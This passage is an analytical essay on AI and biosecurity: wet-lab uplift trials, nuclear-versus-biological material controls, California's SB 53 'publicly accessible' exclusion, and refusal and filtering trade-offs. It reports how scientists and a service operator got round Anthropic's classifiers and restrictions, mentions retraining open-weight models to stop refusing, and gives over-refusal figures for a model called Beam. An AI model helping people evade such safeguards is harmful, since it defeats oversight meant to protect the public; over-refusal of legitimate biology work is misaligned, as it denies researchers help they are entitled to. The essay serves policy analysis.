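The reanalysis of Active Site's trial complicates that conclusion. A large share of the failures in DNA assembly began with choices made on a computer, where models should have performed best. The questions put to the models seem to have differed from those used in tests. Experts write the test questions and include all the relevant details, whereas Active Site's participants had to write their own. Some of the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory may therefore come from how well the questions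 were posed.

The computer-based study found a similar problem. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give. Some may have rejected correct answers or failed to ask the most useful questions. This shortfall could shrink as people get used to AI, or as models get better at asking for the information they need. Uplift could then grow even if the models' knowledge of biology did not improve.

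The gap also affects how much confidence to place in tests that involve no novices. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that a test score is evidence about one task under particular conditions, and that people need further evidence before they apply it to the world. For instance, a model that can find errors that researchers have inserted into a published procedure may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Batalis concludes that people should be clear about which part of a claim they have measured and which part they are inferring, not that the tests are bad.

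### What forecasters expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the survey. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence.

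| Group | Internet alone | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected novices to do better than they did, with or without AI, and the error was larger for the AI group. If 27 percent had succeeded, 21 people would have finished instead of four.

The forecasters may have been less wrong about the relative size of the effect. A rise from 12 to 27 percent is a 2.25-fold gain, which is within the range of 0.24 to 2.62 that the trial could not rule out. The virologists had the worst forecasts in absolute terms, but their medians imply a gain of only about 1.3-fold, very close to the pooled estimate for the core sequence. They seem to have overestimated how easily a beginner could do work they find routine, rather than how much AI would help. This is only a guess,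 because the sample included just 17 virologists, but the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed made a similar mistake.

The survey also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems reasonable, because the question included laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled groups or governments, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about those.

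Forecasters also said how different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate of the chance of such an outbreak would be 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift for novices would therefore roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk, but nobody has data to check whether the risk would rise by that much.

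The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts look low given the later reanalysis, since the forecasters presumably did not know how many of the failures had followed a wrong choice that newer models might prevent. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expect them to rise in the near term. But the forecasters had just seen that good test scores do not always lead to success in the laboratory.

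### What is known about newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a wet-lab trial of the models released late in the year. The evidence about them comes from written tests, computer-based tasks and simulations.

AI overtook the experts on written tests some time ago. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every human expert on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes high capability across its biology tests for the company's latest flagship model. Some scores were higher than those of earlier models and others were lower, with no distinct jump. This is only mildly reassuring, because once models outscore the experts, the tests are a poor guide to whether further improvement would matter to a beginner in a lab.

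OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Many older tests use charts and images that scientists chose for publication, which tend to be much tidier than what a person sees in a laboratory. The new tasks are closer to what Active Site's participants faced when something went wrong, although the agents still receive data that someone competent collected.

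OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 also includes an outside group's test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the test took place in simulation and used harmless organisms. A simulation can test whether a model chooses sensible steps in a sensible order, but it is much less able to test what happens when a person carries out a step clumsily, as novices in a trial often do.

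Newer trials are lacking partly because they take so long to run. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to an essay by someone who worked on it, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AI companies often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and they launched four new frontier models during the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

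Money seems to be less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for creating a leading written test in biology. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are there. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. It argues that the first trial has made later ones more useful by establishing how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

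The same essay warns that trials could underestimate what AI makes possible, because people may need months to learn to use a new model well and other developers may build tools that make it more helpful. Neither wet-lab trial included trained biologists. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

Even frequent trials would be more useful for models that people can use only through the developer's own service than for open-weight models. If a trial finds a worrying effect, the developer can still tighten the protections on its service, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

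## How far biological materials can be controlled like plutonium

Outside a laboratory trial, governments can try to reduce access, the *A* in the formula *P* = *K* × *A* × *E*, and people who favour this usually cite plutonium as an example. Nuclear controls have worked fairly well, but several of the reasons they work do not apply to living things.

### Why fissile material is a good thing to control

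The main reason for controlling fissile material such as plutonium is that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes such material as "essential for all types of nuclear explosives", from the earliest kind to the most advanced.

Fissile material is also hard to make. Neither plutonium nor highly enriched uranium occurs in nature in a usable form, so a state needs either an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium. The SIPRI appendix lists only 23 significant enrichment plants worldwide, in 14 countries, and some are not running. Building one takes the resources of a government or a large company, and so far no terrorist group has been able to do it.

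As a result, few countries hold weapons-usable nuclear material. NTI (2023) counted 22 with at least a kilogram. The figure in January 2012 was 32, according to NTI's *Global Nuclear Security Gains*, so governments have managed to reduce the number. Russia and the United States together hold about 80 percent of the world's stock.

Finally, fissile material is easy to account for, because a kilogram in storage will still be a kilogram next year unless somebody moves or uses it.

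### Accounting, inspection and guards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, runs most of the international system of accounting and inspection known as nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the accounting to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what its government has reported, then check that the material is there. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.

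The arithmetic behind the audit is simple:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15. It should end the year with 105. If inspectors find 103, somebody has to explain the missing two kilograms. Measurements are never exact, and at a large plant even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and detectors to watch the material between visits. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

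In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material, leaving open whether they also had undeclared material.

Safeguards exist to catch a government that diverts its own nuclear material, and an inspector who visits a few times a year will not stop a thief. Each country organises its own physical protection to prevent theft, using guards, barriers, secure transport and checks on staff. Standards may be slipping. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in NTI's 2023 index, the first fall since the index began.

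### How much of the stock the system covers

Inspectors see little of the world's fissile material, which people who cite plutonium as a model of control may not realise. The table gives estimates in tonnes for the start of 2025, from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium | Total |
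|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 | 1,810 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 | 1,240 |
| Under international safeguards or other monitoring | about 8 | 165 | about 173 |

Less than a tenth of the stock is under safeguards or monitoring, and even that includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably does not currently inspect.

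Most of the rest belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons, which have no general duty to let inspectors count it. This gap matters more for preventing theft, since a thief could use material from any country, than for stopping new nuclear states, since the inspection system concentrates on countries without the bomb.

Civilian plutonium, too, is only partly under international safeguards. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of it at the end of 2024, about five tonnes more than a year earlier. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* puts the amount under safeguards at about 146 tonnes. Governments have made various promises not to use the other 232 tonnes for military purposes, but it is not inspected. "Civilian" is also a loose term here, since most of the 49 tonnes in the American declaration is probably still in weapon components. China's last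 reported figure was for the end of 2016.

Outsiders can only estimate the military stocks. The SIPRI appendix puts Russia's weapons uranium at 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120. That margin of error is larger than all the highly enriched uranium outside Russia and the United States. Russia presumably has better figures, but nobody else can check them.

Efforts to reduce the stocks have stalled as well. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. In October Russia formally left a joint agreement on disposing of plutonium from weapons, which it had suspended in 2016. India and Pakistan are still making material for their military programmes, and Israel probably is too.

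### What has gone missing

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and 359 of them probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only about 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material. Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which nobody could turn into a nuclear weapon.

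When police or customs officers seized material that might be usable in a weapon, the amount was usually measured in grams. A few seizures involved kilograms, the last in 1994. This is probably the best evidence that physical control works against smugglers.

This evidence is not conclusive, though, because the database covers only what states find, and reporting is voluntary, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The SIPRI appendix also mentions a possible loss of far more than a few grams. Israel may have illicitly obtained about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965. If so, material control failed in the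 country that had worked hardest on nuclear secrecy.

Iran is the most serious current case. In June 2025 it had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board. The IAEA treats anything above 20 percent as directly usable in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. A year later the IAEA told its members it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reports.

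Enrichment plants can also be hard to locate. Iran declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning or soon after. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

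North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2009. According to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*, outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, traces in the air and seismic readings. Estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

Material control has not stopped every determined government, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. But it has made the bomb slow and expensive to get, and has often given other countries some warning. It has probably worked much better against terrorists, who cannot build plants to make the material and would have to steal or buy it.

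Inspectors have lost track of the uranium in Iran, but because uranium is countable, they at least know roughly how much they are looking for. They would not know this about a missing collection of microbes.

### Comparing the two kinds of material

*Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens*, an Arms Control Association article written soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, compares pathogens with fissile materials and concludes that governments cannot control pathogens to the same extent. The table broadly follows that comparison and adds what each difference means for control.

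| Property | Fissile material | Biological material | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | The amount stays the same | Living material multiplies | Correct books do not prove that nothing has left |
| Origin | Industrial plants only | Often found in nature | Guarding laboratories leaves other sources open |
| Amount that matters | Kilograms | A very small sample | A theft is hard to notice |
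| Variety | Two main materials | Many different organisms | A control list is long and never quite complete |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Nothing that instruments can pick up from a distance | Border checks and searches find little |
| Lawful uses | Few outside the military | Many in medicine, research and industry | Strict rules burden useful work |
| Holders | A small number of sites | Laboratories of many kinds, in many countries | There are far more people to check |

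Growth is the biggest problem for the analogy with plutonium, because it makes audits by quantity unreliable. The equation for nuclear material works only because plutonium cannot replace itself. If someone removes a tiny part of a living culture, both the remainder and the removed part can grow back. An audit could then find the expected amount even though the material was now in two places.

In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that relying too much on counting vials is counterproductive because it makes people feel safer than they are. "Select agents" are the microbes and toxins that American law regulates most strictly. The committee preferred controlling who can reach the material and recording which agents a laboratory has and where it keeps them.

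Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, American inspectors may still require a laboratory to open any stored container so that they can check it vial by vial. These counts are useful because a missing vial is a good reason to investigate, and people who know that someone will count may keep better records. But a full count of vials is only weak evidence that nothing has been taken, unlike a full count of plutonium, which is strong evidence.

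The guidance also seems to allow for this difference. Laboratories must account for all the toxins they have, but the inventory rule covers microbes only when they are in long-term storage. Toxins, which are poisonous substances, do not reproduce, so in this respect they are more like plutonium than like microbes. Counting biological material makes more sense the closer it is to being inert, and stored microbes are at least not growing.

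Most pathogens exist in nature, so securing laboratory stocks does not remove every source. Smallpox is the main exception, since it no longer exists in the wild and officially survives in only two repositories. It is the pathogen that governments can control most like plutonium, although guarding the repositories does not control material that someone might make from synthetic DNA.

Restricting access to laboratory collections is still useful. The Arms Control Association article points out that natural samples vary a great deal and that many would be unsuitable for a weapon. Someone without that access has to rely on a much less dependable source, which takes more time and skill. The restriction is more like limiting a country to poor uranium ore than denying it uranium altogether.

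The small amounts involved also change how to read the smuggling data. Nearly all the seizures of weapons-usable nuclear material were of grams, which is reassuring because a bomb needs far more. A theft of a few grams from a microbe collection would be worrying. Guards and fences are also less useful when the stolen item is so small and the thief may be a member of staff, like the researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Checks on staff therefore matter more in biology, but they are less reliable than weighing nuclear material.

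Governments cannot easily solve this by cutting the number of holders, as they did with weapons-usable nuclear material, because most countries can manage without highly enriched uranium but not without laboratories that diagnose infections or develop vaccines. Equipment raises the same difficulty because, as Tucker (2002) noted, it is "dual-use", meaning that it also has peaceful purposes. An unexplained order for enrichment equipment is alarming, but an order for laboratory equipment is usually for a new laboratory.

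### Which part of the analogy survives

Plutonium control involves both controlling access to something a project physically needs and counting a scarce stock to make sure none goes missing. The first approach applies to biology, because biological work also needs supplies, equipment, services and a place to do it, and a government can attach conditions to some of these. The second mostly doesn't apply, except to toxins and a few special cases such as smallpox.

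Biological controls can lower *A* but are unlikely to bring it to zero, which changes the conclusion about information. The table below uses the same invented numbers as before, with *E* at 0.1 throughout.

| | Knowledge (*K*) at 0.5 | Knowledge (*K*) at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls, *A* = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Stronger controls, *A* = 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Complete control, *A* = 0 | 0 | 0 |

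Stronger controls cut the chance of success to a fifth of what it is under weak ones, however much a would-be misuser knows. Someone with perfect knowledge under the stronger controls has a lower chance (0.002) than someone with half that knowledge under the weak ones (0.005). This is a good argument for spending effort on physical controls, and it doesn't depend on comparing biological materials to plutonium.

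But better knowledge still doubles the chance of success in each of the first two rows. It makes no difference only in the bottom row, which represents a bomb-maker with no fissile material. People who want governments to control materials *instead of* text are therefore relying on the part of the nuclear analogy that fails. Those who want governments to control materials *as well as* text need only the part that holds, but they still have to show that a particular restriction on information would lower *K* by enough to justify its drawbacks.

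How far *A* can fall also depends on who is trying to make a weapon. A government can build its own laboratories and train its own staff. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays on state programmes, says that controls on materials or knowledge "will likely prove challenging" as a way to stop states, so it concentrates on making them not want the weapons. Physical controls probably do more against small groups, which have to buy nearly everything they use from outside suppliers. Checks on DNA orders are one attempt to take advantage of that dependence.

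### Whether nuclear secrecy helped

Defenders of information controls can fairly reply that nobody has ever tried controlling fissile material without also keeping secrets. Secrecy may be part of the reason few countries have nuclear weapons, and the nuclear record cannot show that material controls alone would have worked as well.

Biosecurity policy has also often combined controls on materials with controls on information. A paper published by the Acronym Institute, comparing American and German rules, lists both limits on access to pathogens and limits on publishing sensitive scientific information as ordinary parts of biosecurity.

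The reply is stronger for some secrets than for others. The Nth Country Experiment and the *Progressive* case suggest that secrecy about weapon design had largely failed by 1979. Yet few new nuclear states followed. Judging from so few cases, keeping designs secret seems to have added little protection while the material was hard to get.

Secrecy about how to make the material, by contrast, helps protect the bottleneck itself. If enriching uranium became cheap and easy, many small plants would replace the few large ones, and inspectors would find them much harder to detect. The Atomic Energy Commission seems to have understood this in the 1960s, when it asked private companies to stop their enrichment research. The secrecy was not completely effective, since Libya later bought centrifuges, but it is hard to say how many other countries would have tried if the knowledge had been freely available.

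The useful question for biology is therefore which information would make the physical work easier. Nuclear officials could at least try to separate knowledge of how to design a weapon from knowledge of how to produce its material, which was the harder task. Biology has no such clear line, because knowing how to work with an organism is a large part of being able to produce it. This gives some support for caution about new findings that would make production easier, but much less for restricting what is already in textbooks, because that knowledge was public when today's bottlenecks were measured.

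## When AI systems give out information that is already public

Restricting textbook knowledge does little good when anyone can read the textbook, so an AI company may achieve little by stopping its chatbot from repeating it. But people use chatbots for more than looking up facts, and "it is already public" justifies some answers much better than others.

### What an answer can add

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a common laboratory technique works, and it gives the explanation taught in any introductory course. Someone planning harm could find the same explanation in a library in minutes, so a refusal would protect almost nobody and would hinder a great many students.

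In a longer conversation, a model can pick out the relevant sources from thousands, combine them, adapt the result to one person's circumstances and point out that person's mistakes. Every fact in the answer may be public even though nobody has published the answer as a whole.

An AI system can help a lot just by picking out the right answers from public sources. Suppose a project depends on three questions, and the public literature contains ten conflicting answers to each, only one of which is right. Someone who picks at random gets all three right one time in 1,000. Someone who relies on a model that is right 80 percent of the time gets all three right about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). Real readers do much better than chance because they can judge sources and test ideas. An expert might gain nothing from the model, but a novice could gain a great deal without learning anything secret.

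Models may also be unusually good at combining facts from different fields. Anthropic thinks they can develop a breadth of knowledge across subdisciplines that human experts struggle to match.

The evidence that AI systems help would-be misusers by giving out public information is mixed. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared attack plans that non-experts wrote using an Amazon model with plans that others wrote using a search engine. They were concerned that a model could help people turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". Some of the model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. In Active Site's laboratory trial, wrong advice probably cancelled out some of the help the models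 could have given.

### The exclusion in state law

California included a version of the "already public" argument in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

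According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible". The information must be available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad set of data, such as the models behind the leading chatbots.

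This exclusion reduces what developers have to plan for under SB 53. It may also reduce what they have to report, since the incidents they must report to the state include harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model's answer led to many deaths but a court found that the same information was available in a library, the developer might have had no duty to report the deaths as that kind of incident. The exclusion does not give a model permission to provide particular answers, because SB 53 does not regulate individual answers.

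The wording seems to have come from a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion, word for word. The wording matches because of how the bill was negotiated. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that negotiators agreed to replace much of it.

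A version of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly has identical wording, and the enacted law kept the exclusion, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both the Illinois and New York laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Both law firms summarise the exclusion as covering public information, but they leave out the important condition that the source must not be a foundation model.

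### What "substantially similar form" leaves open

SB 53 does not define "substantially similar form". The term clearly covers a paragraph that closely follows an encyclopedia article, and clearly excludes a new discovery, which is not publicly accessible in any form. Most of the answers people worry about fall between these two cases.

Probably the most important unclear case is when a model combines sources, such as drawing on ten papers to produce one set of guidance. On what seems to be the more natural reading of the law, the exclusion would not cover most of what the model adds by combining them. The law refers to "a source", and no single source contains the guidance. The word "form" also suggests that legislators cared about more than the facts, since otherwise they could have stopped at "publicly accessible". A developer could still argue that the exclusion covers all of the guidance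 because each piece of information in it is public.

Tailored advice raises a similar problem, because a textbook may contain the general principle but not a model's diagnosis of what went wrong in someone's experiment. A simpler explanation of the same principle is harder to classify. Someone who could not follow the original may find the simpler version much more useful, yet most people would probably call the two substantially similar.

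"Publicly accessible" is not entirely clear either. A paper that costs $40 to read is presumably accessible, and so is a book that only a few libraries hold, though hardly anyone will find it. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren did not count a report as public just because a library had shelved it by mistake. It is unclear whether a court would treat a leaked document the same way under SB 53.

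Developers will be the first to decide these questions, because they write their own safety frameworks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that adopts a broad but defensible reading is therefore probably not violating this rule. Starting in 2027, a state department must review three of the law's definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

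### Comparing a model with other models

Some developers instead assess whether their model adds anything to what people can already get from other models. In November 2026, Reflection AI rated the biological risk of Beam, its first open-weight model, as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

Reflection AI tested Beam against 12 other open models. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam came first with 61 percent, but four others were within about a point of it. Beam therefore adds very little to what the other models offer. All 13 models scored far above the 31 percent needed to beat the typical expert.

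Reflection AI also ran a small written exercise in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nobody worked without AI, so the exercise could not measure how much more either model helps than a search engine does. But most people in both groups scored zero, which suggests that neither model helped a typical novice much with that task.

If a dozen similar models can already be downloaded, withholding one more protects almost nobody. A company deciding whether to release a single model may therefore be right to compare it with the models already available.

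Small additions can build up, though, when every company uses it. Suppose each new model is 10 percent more helpful to a misuser than the last, and each developer considers that negligible. After *n* releases, the total gain is 1.1ⁿ − 1.

| Release | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
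| Fifth | 10% | 61% |

Five negligible steps compound to a 61 percent increase, and eight would more than double the original level, even though no developer in the chain has broken its own rule. Real progress is less regular, and it is hard to express how much a system helps someone misuse it as one number, but the problem does not depend on the exact figures.

SB 53 avoids this by comparing a model's output with sources other than foundation models, so the developer of the fifth model cannot exclude information just because the fourth model already gives it out. This baseline will still move as the public literature grows, but a new AI model does not move it directly.

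AI output may indirectly change what counts as already public. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the law does not make clear whether the source is the website or the chatbot. This will matter more as AI writes more of what people publish. Developers might also bring other models back into the comparison, because the law's definition covers only risks to which a model would "materially contribute". A developer could argue that its model contributes little if users could have done the same with another company's model.

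SB 53 may not apply to Beam. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, Beam's initial training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, though the law also counts later stages of training.

Critics can fairly object that, under the law's baseline, one developer may be blamed for a risk that exists mostly because of others. The simplest answer is to publish both a comparison with other models, which shows what one release changes, and a comparison with non-AI sources, which shows how much the whole field has added.

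### Anthropic's five cases

Most of this debate is about novices asking for facts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which the users were all working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. The company was worried because their research could also have supported a weapons programme, and because they or the services they used had got round its restrictions on where people can use Claude, its AI model.

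Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The classifiers acted very differently in the five cases.

| Case | What the user wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application for research on altering a virus | The classifier blocked the requests |
| 2 | Help over several weeks with planning and analysing virus research | The classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
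| 3 | A complete grant application for research on another group of viruses | Claude drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | Help with a collection of toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | The work went ahead largely unhindered |
| 5 | Help with redesigning toxins, mostly with stated medical aims | The work went ahead largely unhindered |

Anthropic estimated that the help in the second case was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given, which is a partial success for the protections. The first case was less successful than it looks, because the operator of the service behind the accounts was back within days of Anthropic banning them in May, and Claude later helped edit some of the research group's work.

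In the last two cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it. It is meant to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were experts working on new compounds. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, and a classifier cannot tell which one the user intends. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for users it has reason to trust.

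The argument that information is already public has little bearing on these cases, because the scientists could read the literature themselves and seem to have wanted speed, analysis and drafting more than facts. A finished proposal for an experiment that nobody has done would not already be public, so SB 53's exclusion probably would not cover it. But it is unclear whether helping to write one counts as "expert-level assistance" in making a weapon, because that depends on what the research was for, which Anthropic could not establish.

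Outside experts warned against drawing strong conclusions from the cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying it was impossible to determine whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens involved are existing public health threats, so scientists have good reasons to study them. Koblentz added that getting round Anthropic's restrictions could mean that the scientists were being secretive, or just that they wanted the best tools for their careers. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

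Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists, so outsiders cannot check its account. The cases are still fairly good evidence that skilled people want this kind of help and that companies cannot reliably tell good uses from bad by content alone. They are weak evidence that AI has helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat.

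The first case also gives some support to Reflection AI's view. The service's developer arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not reveal which model this was or whether it answered. If it did answer, Claude's refusal did little more than change which company supplied the help. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, similarly complained that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to test their models for such risks.

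### Removing knowledge from the training data

Refusals are a weak protection for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data to try to keep the model from ever learning it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered ones but performed about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of text about biological threats, which was more than ten times better than protections that developers add after training.

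But when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the missing information in a prompt, as a search tool might, the models could use it. Filtering doesn't remove anything from the public literature, so a model that can search the web can look up much of what its developers removed, provided that it or its user can choose the right search terms. Filtering is therefore probably less useful the easier the knowledge is to find.

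The models were also small by current standards. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, and a model of that size might be better at working out missing facts from the rest of biology.

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* treats filtering as imperfect but worthwhile. Its guess is that filtering virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the risk from an open-weight model to a half or a third, because restoring the knowledge would be a nuisance and might not work as well. It also estimates, very uncertainly, that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a severe pandemic. If that is anywhere near right, halving the risk would be very valuable. The post still concludes that the benefits of releasing such models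 probably outweigh the harm, mainly because outside researchers could use them to study larger dangers from AI.

Not every developer filters biology out of its training data. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training data, but postponed filters for specific types of harm until future models. This may partly explain how much Beam knows about pathogens.

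### What refusals cost legitimate researchers

Beam's results also give some idea of how often a system that refuses harmful requests fails to answer harmless ones. In a general test that covered many kinds of harm, it refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. But it answered 97.2 percent of a set of harmless biology questions, some of them on sensitive topics.

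Even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, because nearly everyone who asks about biology has a good reason. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from people who intend harm. If it refused biology questions at the same rates as Beam, which refused 64.6 percent of high-risk requests, it would block six or seven of the ten and refuse about 28,000 of the others. The figure of ten is hypothetical, and most ordinary questions are probably less likely to trigger a refusal than the ones in the test. But if attempts to cause harm rarely succeed and are catastrophic when they do, someone could reasonably accept thousands of mistaken refusals to prevent one success.

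This calculation undercounts refusals of legitimate work, because the biology test scores some of them as correct. Of its 398 high-risk requests, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused about two-thirds of these, and each refusal counted as correct. Refusing such requests makes sense for anonymous members of the public, but a virologist with a real project would still have to go elsewhere.

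Developers can reduce the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but with some loss in performance. In one stage of Beam's training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage reversed most of the fall in answers but also about half of the rise in refusals. In an earlier experiment, Reflection AI used a larger model for safety training, which nearly halved the rate of mistaken refusals but slightly weakened performance on harmful requests.

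The easier a fact is to find, the less a refusal to state it hinders misusers, and the less it inconveniences honest users. If finding the fact takes a week in a library, a refusal hinders a misuser more but also wastes more of a researcher's time. So "it is already public" is a weaker argument against refusals than it first appears, at least when the answer is a short search away.

Filtering has a similar drawback, since a vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model gets one that knows less about their field. The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found lets the researcher reduce this problem by giving the model the relevant papers.

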